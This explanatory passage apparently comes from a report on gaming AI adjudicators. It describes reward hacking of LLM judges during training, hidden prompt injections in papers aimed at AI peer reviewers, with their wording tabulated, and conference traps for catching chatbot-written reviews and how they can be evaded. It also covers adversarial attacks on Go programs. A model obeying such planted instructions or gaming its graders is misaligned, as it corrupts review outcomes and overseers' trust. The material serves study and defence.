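Here d, the distance from the starting model, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the judge's flaws affect quality as selection continues. Quality is zero at the start by definition, so a return to zero means the answers are no better than the starting model's average.

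With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d. Quality therefore peaks at d = 5, where it is

5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5.

It then declines, and at d = 10 it is back to

10 × (1 − 1) = 0.

Meanwhile, the imperfect judge's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would have no reason to stop at d = 5.

These values illustrate the shape of the curve, not a realistic distance. For best-of-n selection, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The largest test used 60,000 answers per question, which gives a d of about 3.2. Reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula to the reinforcement learning results, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

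Larger judges reached a higher peak. More training data for the judge helped too, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for its effect. So a developer can't use their results to calculate how much data a judge needs to make a planned amount of training safe.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same divergence with modern LLM judges. Their judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a panel of three stronger models applied the same rubric for comparison. With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. The panel unanimously rejected a growing share of the medical criteria that this judge newly credited at each checkpoint,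 rising from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's for 78% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. A trusted measure that uses the judge's own criteria would have missed this.

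### Signals that developers can watch

Answer length is easy to track and can give early warning. In an experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), average length fell from 511 to 46 tokens before accuracy dropped, although a single harmful training example caused this, not a judge. But in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model's answers shrank to nine tokens while its rewards recovered to about their earlier level. It had stopped reasoning but was still learning to pick the right label. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the answers got longer as they got worse. A sudden change in length is a good reason to read the answers, but a stable length doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

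Having people check held-out answers is more direct. Reading five answers from the model in Zhao's failed run would have been enough to reveal the problem. If only 5% of the answers a judge accepts are empty, someone has to read 59 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. The checks also need cases that weren't used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small tuning set, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

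Developers can also mix verified answers into training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising, and giving the judge the true answers for only 1% of the prompts prevented this. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, however, preventing a collapse took a perfect grader on every second training step, so the amount of verification needed depends on how much reward the trick earns.

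Disagreement between judges can expose a trick that works on only one of them, but agreement is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two models to decide whether AI agents had taken planted shortcuts, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled some cases chosen for their difficulty. The two models agreed on 23 of these, but matched the human label on only 18 of the 23. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes because they make many of the same mistakes.

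Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced how such a shared mistake affects a model. They trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model it trained then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, though it still named those of present-day countries. Training with a majority vote of five judges still caused a loss of 85 to 95%. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because the model refused fewer questions of other kinds. The model was avoiding rejection more than gaming the judge, but a vote would likewise fail to remove a loophole that the judges shared. Separate results for each kind of question would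 reveal the loss, but only if the test included former capitals.

Training logs may be the most informative source because they show how the answers change. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and also recorded the score without the bias. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones detected all six cases and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation each missed three cases. All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison measures recall but not false alarms.

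A good estimate of when the gaming began lets the developer go back to a version of the model saved before then. The developer can also act earlier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking the grader before training starts and comparing stricter and more lenient versions of it. Lyu and colleagues' method could help rank the weaknesses found this way by urgency, since it needs only a few thousand sample answers from the model and a test of the judge.

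## Planted signals and hidden prompts in peer review

In peer review, researchers read a submitted paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. Many reviewers now use chatbots, sometimes against the rules. If a reviewer uploads a paper and submits whatever the chatbot writes, the chatbot becomes an adjudicator that the organisers didn't choose and can't inspect. Some authors have put hidden instructions in their papers to influence the chatbot, and some organisers have added their own to catch reviewers who rely on it.

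### Authors who write for the machine

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers, whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes its finding that most of the papers were in computer science. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the preprint server arXiv for typical wording and found 18 such papers, with four types of instruction:

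| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review, in some cases with no criticism | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept | 3 |
| Both of these | 2 |
| A detailed outline, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention | 3 |

Many of the hidden instructions were identical. An author who spoke to the Blog of the APA for *LLM usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025) got the idea from a post on the social network X.

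Lin's count is a minimum, because the search could find only familiar wording in public preprints whose authors had forgotten to remove it. Lin found nothing on four other preprint servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers, but warned that authors could add the text for review and delete it before publication. A case from November 2026 fits that warning. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who investigates suspect research, found an instruction in a preprint of a biomechanics paper, in a tiny text box that sat inside a graph and matched its colour. The journal's version did not contain the box, so a scan of published papers would have missed it. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, has retracted the paper, and the authors confirmed inserting the instruction, according to Tomorrow’s Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can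 sway AI peer review* (2026).

The instructions found in 2025 may not have worked well. In a simple test of one of them, *Publish to Perish* (2025) found that the chatbot still listed weaknesses when told to leave them out. The request for a positive review had no clear effect, because the chatbot was already very positive without it. Lin found that hidden instructions did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin also cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, so better wording can make a large difference.

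Some authors defended their hidden text as a honeypot, a trap for lazy reviewers who break a ban on AI. Lin replies that a real honeypot would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, such as a request to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. All the instructions Lin found favoured the author. They would also have made poor traps, because an author who receives a glowing review can't tell whether a chatbot obeyed the instruction or a person liked the paper. Lin nevertheless calls hiding such text a questionable research practice rather than outright misconduct, since some authors may have copied it without much thought.

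Conferences have since tightened their rules. The author who spoke to the Blog of the APA had a paper rejected for a hidden instruction, although the conference's policies did not explicitly forbid one. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) now explicitly forbids hidden instructions. Its *Peer-review Ethics* allows it to reject every submission by anyone who co-wrote a paper containing one, even if that person did not know about it. This gives co-authors a reason to check the file, but it can punish people who trusted a colleague.

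Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes an attack that rewords only the abstract, about 3.5% of the paper's text, and leaves the experiments and conclusions unchanged. When the AI reviewer had first suggested rejection, the attack succeeded more than half the time. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or what the reviewer asked it to do. A scan for concealed text can't detect this attack, and a rule against it would be hard to write because authors are supposed to polish their abstracts.

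### How ICML marked its papers

ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions and had 17,886 reviewers. Many were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. Reviewers stated their preference between two policies. One banned language models from every stage of reviewing, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the paper or drafting the review. The organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who preferred the permissive policy.

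Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each paper, software drew two phrases at random and added a hidden instruction to the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a language model and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit the two phrases without noticing. The organisers searched each review for the pair assigned to that paper, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and mentioned it.

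Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested whether leading models would follow the hidden instructions, and most did so more than 80% of the time. The result may depend on how a model reads the PDF, since one that works from an image of the page might never receive the hidden text.

### Why a false match is so unlikely

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the method. It chooses the phrase at random, independently of anything the reviewer does, so a reviewer who habitually uses a particular phrase can be wrongly flagged for it only if that phrase is drawn for that paper. Looking for phrases that language models use more often than people do would repeatedly flag reviewers who naturally write that way.

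In the version with one phrase per paper, the organisers count every appearance of every candidate phrase in all the reviews, before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper. If all the reviews are human, each appearance has a chance of only 1 in N of being the assigned phrase, where N is the number of candidates. The chance of even one false flag in the whole batch is therefore at most

number of appearances / N.

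Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. One type of signal, an invented citation with a random surname and year, had 109,989 candidates. These appeared by chance about 320 times in the 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, so the limit was 320 / 109,989, or about 0.3%. If the limit is too high, the method discards the reviews and phrases with the most appearances until the limit is low enough. It can then no longer catch anyone through the discarded ones.

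Rao and colleagues tested three types of planted signal on models that are now old. They also took two sets of real reviews, one from before ChatGPT's release and one from after, with 38,050 reviews in total, and added 100 AI reviews marked with a planted signal to each set.

| Signal | Candidates | Models inserted it | Survived rewording by another model | AI reviews caught, with the chance of any false flag held to 1% |
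|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 100% |
| Random opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% | 4–6% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% | 0% |

None of the tests in the last column flagged a real review. The technical terms failed because almost every human review contained at least one of the 1,000 candidates, so the method had to discard too much. The method therefore needs a large set of candidates.

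ICML's use of two phrases makes false matches much rarer. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. That is not yet the chance of wrongly flagging a review, because a review may contain several dictionary phrases and therefore many pairs. If it contains m of them, the chance that both assigned phrases are among them is

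m(m − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999).

If every human review contained eight dictionary phrases by coincidence, the chance of a false match would be about 1 in 500 million per review. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000. The organisers give the same figure, although they did not publish the number of phrases per review. With only one phrase per paper, the same assumption would produce two or three false matches.

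So few coincidental matches are expected with this method that a match is strong evidence of cheating even if very few reviewers cheat. In the scan of Brazilian court filings, by contrast, only about a third of the flags were confirmed, largely because hidden instructions were so rare. Ordinary detectors of AI-written text are much riskier than this method. One that wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews could lead to 530 false accusations in a batch of 53,000.

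The calculation covers only coincidental matches, so a reviewer could still be accused unfairly in other ways. A match establishes that a language model processed the paper and that some of its output reached the review, but not how much of the review the model wrote or whether the reviewer also read the paper. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

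### What the trap caught and what it missed

The organisers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. They deleted these reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 reciprocal reviewers responsible for them had broken the ban.

These people had broken a rule they had agreed to follow, but they were not authors gaming a judge, and the trap did not test for that. The case is still relevant to gaming because a reciprocal reviewer who submits a chatbot's answer gets credit for work without doing it, much like a student who submits a machine-written essay.

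How many violators escaped depends on what counts as a violation. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers anonymously in July, after the review process had ended, and left out those the trap had caught. Of the 732 respondents who reported being under the ban, 22.5% admitted to using a language model. About 63% of all reviewers were under the ban, or roughly 11,300 people. If the survey represents the rest of them fairly, about 2,400 violators escaped, and the trap's recall was

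506 / (506 + 2,400) ≈ 17%.

This is only a rough estimate, since few reviewers responded and some may have concealed their use even in an anonymous survey. But many of the uses reviewers admitted to would have left no signal in the review. Across both policies, the most common uses were polishing their own text and getting help to understand the paper. The trap may have caught a much larger share of the reviewers who pasted in a whole AI-written review.

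An AI-text detector gave a higher estimate of use, classifying only 52% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as written by people. Kim and colleagues treat this as imperfect evidence, partly because these detectors often mistake polished human writing for machine writing.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their trap as easy to evade. A reviewer can find and remove the hidden text, reword the answer or use a model that ignores the instruction. The method was public for almost the whole review period, so the 506 reviewers it caught were probably among the least careful. Rao and colleagues tested some of these evasions. When they asked GPT-4o whether a paper contained hidden text meant to make an AI review detectable, it found the instruction at most 19% of the time, and sometimes obeyed it even after finding it. Cutting off the last page, where the instruction usually was, would work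 better. Moving the instruction to an earlier page guards against this, but the signal then appeared in only 21% to 46% of reviews.

It is also unclear how much the banned behaviour harmed decisions. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% of them to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were almost the same for both sets. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The ban did change behaviour. Among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, the detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written, compared with 35% among those assigned to the permissive policy. But so many reviewers under both policies used language models that Kim and colleagues can't tell from the experiment what would happen if reviewers delegated everything. The case for enforcement therefore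 rests more on confidentiality, and on the promise to authors who had asked for a review without AI, than on better decisions.

### Researchers' objections

Later in 2026, another large conference, NeurIPS, used hidden instructions to catch reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that computer scientist Sören Auer objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. Both may be right, since authors can support a trap that offends careful reviewers.

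Planted text can also lead reviewers to penalise innocent authors. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made the hidden text visible, and at first rejected a paper, believing its authors had tried to cheat. Auer withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the trap online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake and never discovered it. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the paper, but this did not help where a reviewer lowered the score without reporting it. Organisers could reduce the risk by announcing in advance that they may mark papers and by asking reviewers to report hidden text instead of judging it themselves. The announcement would also warn the people they want to catch, but ICML's trap found hundreds of violations despite being public, so losing some detections might be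 tolerable.

The choice of phrases matters too. According to The Transmitter, one of the NeurIPS signals was "The claims of the paper", which many people might write without an AI's help. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. If NeurIPS did use a few ordinary phrases in many papers, the guarantee Rao and colleagues proved would not apply, and the organisers would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

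Atito's broader complaint is that hidden prompts don't address the larger problems of peer review and put too much blame on reviewers. The ICML survey gives this some support, because many respondents who admitted doubtful uses blamed their workload. The argmin essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* goes further, calling the operation absurd, mocking the hours spent checking about 800 reviews by hand, and predicting that next year reviewers will scan for the marks before uploading a paper. Some survey respondents likewise called the trap "already obsolete". The complaint about hand-checking is the weakest part of this criticism. At five minutes each, 800 checks take about 67 hours, which is little for a conference of this size and worthwhile when a mistake could get someone's paper rejected.

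The penalties also raise a question of fairness. Rejecting a paper regardless of its merits because one of its authors broke a reviewing rule also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong. Deleting reviews can delay decisions on other people's papers. The threat of rejection probably deters more than a reprimand would, but a ban on submitting the following year would target the person responsible more directly.

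Several respondents proposed giving reviewers an approved chatbot that keeps logs. This would let organisers observe how reviewers use AI instead of inferring it from two phrases. It would not stop reviewers from using another chatbot, but it would remove one reason to do so. Organisers would also know which system they needed to protect from authors' hidden instructions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence already runs a system of this kind at its conference, where every paper receives an unscored AI-generated review alongside the human ones.

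### The same technique used for attack and defence

In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) at the University of Turin compared hidden text that serves authors with hidden text that serves organisers. They chose 100 computer science papers from before November 2022 so that the papers and their human reviews predated ChatGPT. They added hidden instructions to the papers and uploaded them to ChatGPT and Gemini in 5,600 trials. ChatGPT followed the instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%.

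The lead author gives separate rates for four of the five instructions (Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*):

| Hidden instruction | Purpose | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an enthusiastic review | attack | 92.9% | 85.6% |
| Write a harsh review | attack | 52.8% | 79.0% |
| Refuse to write a review | defence | 80.3% | 89.8% |
| Insert a phrase with disguised letters | defence | 90.3% | 88.8% |

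The disguised letters are Cyrillic characters that look like Latin ones, so a program can find the phrase but a person reading the review can't see anything odd. The fifth instruction, also a defence, sends the user to a web page where the organiser can log the visit. According to Search Engine Journal, the published version of the study covered 42,000 outputs and found success rates above 98% for the enthusiastic review, the refusal and the redirection.

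The figures for enthusiastic reviews probably exaggerate the effect of the attack, because *Publish to Perish* found that chatbots often praise papers without being told to. Torrielli compared the tone of the manipulated reviews with that of human ones, but tone is a poor predictor of the verdict. Human reviews averaged 0.827 for accepted papers and 0.816 for rejected ones on the scale used. The results for harsh reviews are better evidence that the attack controls the review, because a chatbot is less likely to write a harsh one unprompted. Gemini's average fell to about zero when the hidden prompt asked for a harsh review.

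Placing the instruction at the beginning of the paper instead of the end raised its success rate by about 14 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini. In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues found that the end of the last page worked better than positions in the middle. An organiser might therefore do best to put the instruction on the first page, which a reviewer also can't remove without losing the abstract.

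Torrielli argues that attack and defence are symmetric, so organisers can't plant a reliable signal unless authors can also reliably manipulate the review. This is true of a model that obeys any text it reads. But ChatGPT inserted the disguised phrase 90% of the time and wrote a harsh review only 53% of the time, so models already treat some instructions differently. Developers might train a model to resist text that biases its judgment while still obeying harmless requests. However, they would have no particular reason to keep it obeying harmless hidden requests, and a model that ignored all hidden text would be safer for most users. Better protection against dishonest authors will therefore probably make the organisers' planted signals less effective.

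If a hidden prompt makes the chatbot refuse to write the review, it immediately stops the reviewer from relying on the chatbot, and nobody has to be accused. But the refusal also reveals the prompt, so the reviewer can remove it and try again. If the prompt instead makes the chatbot insert a phrase without alerting the reviewer, the organiser gets evidence, but only after the reviewer has used the chatbot.

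### Could some manipulation be useful?

In *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) models a case in which authors' hidden instructions do some good. He assumes that AI reviews take referees so little effort that they may delegate everything. If AI reviews are also inaccurate, acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, and the market for reviewed papers collapses. Gans then adds hidden instructions to the model, with some chance that the journal detects them. When that chance is intermediate, only authors with weak papers take the risk. Detection then reveals which papers are weak, and referees respond by reading some papers themselves. This can keep the market going and raise total welfare above its level without manipulation.

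A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why the chance of detection has to be moderate. Suppose that an AI reviewer accepts 70% of good papers and 30% of bad ones. A hidden instruction guarantees acceptance unless the journal detects it, in which case the journal rejects the paper. If the chance of detection is p, manipulation succeeds with probability 1 − p. It pays for the author of a bad paper when

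1 − p > 30%, so p < 70%,

and for the author of a good paper only when p < 30%. Between 30% and 70%, only authors of bad papers manipulate.

At a detection rate of 50%, however, a bad paper's chance of acceptance rises from 30% to 50%. Authors manipulate only when it helps them, so manipulation lets in more bad papers as long as referees copy the AI's verdict. Any benefit has to come from referees changing their behaviour. If half of all submissions are good, the share of good papers among those accepted falls from 70% to about 58%. That drop gives referees more reason to read the paper if they care about being right, but not if they only want to finish quickly.

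The same example suggests that the useful range of detection rates is narrow when the AI is poor, which is when Gans's result most depends on it. If the AI accepts 55% of good papers and 45% of bad ones, only detection rates between 45% and 55% separate the two kinds of author. The range would be wider if authors with good papers had more to lose from being caught, such as a reputation. But few journals know their detection rate to within ten percentage points, and authors respond to what they think the rate is.

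It is also unclear whether only weak researchers manipulate reviews. Researchers with good papers may do so if they distrust AI reviewers, and others may copy a template from social media. Nobody has compared the quality of the 18 papers Lin found with similar papers without hidden text. A journal could do this by asking referees who do not know about the hidden text to assess copies with it removed.

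About half of the reviewers in the ICML survey reported using no language model, and 62% of those who explained why cited the policy. This casts doubt on the assumption that referees delegate whenever it is easy. Rules and professional norms kept many of them reading the papers themselves, without any threat from dishonest authors.

Gans finds that the benefit of tolerating some manipulation disappears once AI reviews are of intermediate or high quality. Strong detection is then best, because it lets referees rely on AI entirely. So even in Gans's own model, the argument for tolerating some manipulation weakens as AI improves. Organisers who want referees to read papers can also encourage this more directly with a planted signal, which makes copying from a chatbot risky without letting in any bad papers, as long as reviewers believe it works.

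## Go programs: repaired and beaten again

The board game Go provides a long, well-measured record of people finding an exploit, repairing it and testing again. Every game has an undisputed winner. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They try to surround territory and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been stronger than any human for years.

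A Go program's opponent tries to beat it, whereas a party tries to persuade an adjudicator. But an attacker can practise in private against a copy of either, and can adapt after each repair. In some ways the Go program is easier to defend. Its attacker can only make legal moves, while a party can write almost anything. The program also loses nothing by ignoring tricks, whereas a judge that ignores persuasion may miss a good argument. And a lost game is obvious, but an operator may never learn that a party gamed a ruling. However, an attacker in Go can lose any number of practice games without facing a fee, a fine or a human reviewer.

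### An attacker that plays badly and wins

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but could not read the network's weights. The researchers began with weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

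The first exploit made KataGo pass too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

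The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a trick known as the cyclic attack. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 96% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits and 97% against the original. More search lowered the attack's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games against the original at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

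The attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page of game records, shows that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Its method was also easy to copy. An expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot under normal conditions. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before, which is a strong argument for using automated attacks in adversarial testing.

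### Three defences

KataGo's developer began repairing the program in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. The original attack never beat the December 2023 version, but a newly trained cyclic attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attack, called the "gift" attack, won 91% at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones that a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developer added both attacks to the training positions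 in February 2024, and against the May version their win rates fell to 3% and zero. A new cyclic attack then won 75% at 4,096 visits. Because the researchers started from an older attacker, training it took only 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), about 0.7% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The second defence was nine rounds of repair and attack. In each repair, the program played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The repairs also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the version of KataGo they started from won 66% of games against it.

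The third defence was a different network design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might miss a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top professionals, but a retrained cyclic attack won 78% of games against it, so the convolutional design was not the cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never learn to handle positions it doesn't create.

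| Defence | Old attack wins | New attack wins | New attacker's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 KataGo) | – | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | under 5% at 256 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 26% |
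| Nine rounds, separate attacker | under 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last column includes the compute used to train any older attacker that the new one started from. The transformer's figure is high, at 467%, partly because the researchers had trained the transformer for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for each KataGo version. Adapting the old attacker took 409 GPU-days, so the figure doesn't mean that the transformer was especially hard to attack.

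### Stopping an exploit and stopping its class

Training against an attack stopped that attack almost completely, but never stopped cyclic attacks in general. KataGo's developer explains why in a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*. Rings differ in size, the space inside them, the strength of the stones they enclose and many other features, so there are a huge number of combinations. Rings seldom arise when the program plays itself, so it gets little practice at judging them. An attacker needs only one variant that works and has no reason to look for others, so training on that attacker's games protects against little more than that variant.

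An amateur can defend against this whole class of attacks almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. Tseng and colleagues built a small-board position that Black was winning, but the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the program correctly gave White 1.7%. A human reviewer who looks at the board itself could therefore be valuable even alongside a much stronger machine.

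After a repair, an operator should also report the success rates of the old exploit and of a newly trained attacker separately. The BABEL detector had a perfect score against the old exploit. Against the May 2024 KataGo, the old exploit succeeded 3% of the time and a newly trained attacker 75%.

The repair against early passing held up better, because it removed an option instead of teaching the program to recognise a trick. When the researchers checked the games won by the cyclic attack, none relied on early passing. But fixed rules can have side effects. One later attacker began by passing several times. White receives extra points for moving second, so when this attacker played Black, the program could have won at once by passing too, but a cautious setting stopped it from passing.

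Defences for language models show a similar contrast. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attacker rewrites hidden instructions to get past whatever defence it faces. The two designs that held up best restrict where an AI agent may get the information for each action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. An adjudicator could similarly take some facts only from sources the party doesn't control, such as test results sent directly by a laboratory. This would not help with questions that depend on the parties' own arguments.

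*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypassed published defences against hidden instructions. *Position* (2025) describes the same pattern in systems that predate language models. Their developers used adversarial training to stop simple one-step attacks, but attackers switched to multi-step attacks and later defeated the next defence as well.

### Go in 2026

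The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin had studied the program for months, and won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights. Relying on honest skill, he needed two stones, worth about 18 points, while the expert who used the cyclic attack had won after giving KataGo nine. The versions of KataGo differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

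Shin lost the first game after an unusual second move by KataGo. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him saying this move made a month of preparation useless. Varying a system's behaviour may also make rehearsing against it less reliable, but Shin recovered within days. An adjudicator also can't vary its rulings much without treating similar cases differently.

KataGo has since adopted its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* announces that its Go analysis service now uses them and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Better ordinary play does not necessarily mean better resistance to attack. The earlier transformer also played well, and further training in those experiments made programs stronger but more vulnerable to the original cyclic attack. Testing whether the new networks are safer therefore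 requires a newly trained attacker.

### When a repair is good enough

A repair can protect an operator even if it only makes the next exploit more expensive to find, because most parties game a system for profit. Suppose an exploit costs a party $20,000 to find and earns it $2,500 per case. The party breaks even after eight cases. If the operator repairs the weakness after five, the party loses $7,500. If the next exploit costs three times as much to find, the party needs 24 cases to break even.

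The Go experiments suggest that such an increase is possible. The original cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train. The last attacker in the nine-round series took 7,337, including the training of its predecessors, and won less often. Attackers trained separately took less compute, but they did well only when the program searched little. Two of them won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Unlike the attackers in the series, they had not trained against the intermediate versions of the program, which may have made their task harder. An operator might therefore benefit from keeping its test versions private. But these results are weak evidence of lasting protection, since the original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly improving.

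Over the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. An operator that repairs exploits as parties reveal them could benefit from this difference, but one that wants to find them first has to run the attacks as well. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less compute, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning. They still think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against enough attacks.

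Results for language models give this hope some support. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training an attacker and a defender together cut the success rate of one adaptive method for obtaining harmful answers from 45% to 7%, and of another from 62% to 25%. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that models became more robust when they trained against an attacker that kept learning than when they trained against a fixed one. Training the attacker against several models at once also made its attacks more varied, a variety the Go rounds lacked. Neither experiment tested judges, and a 7% success rate is still too high if a party can try repeatedly for free.

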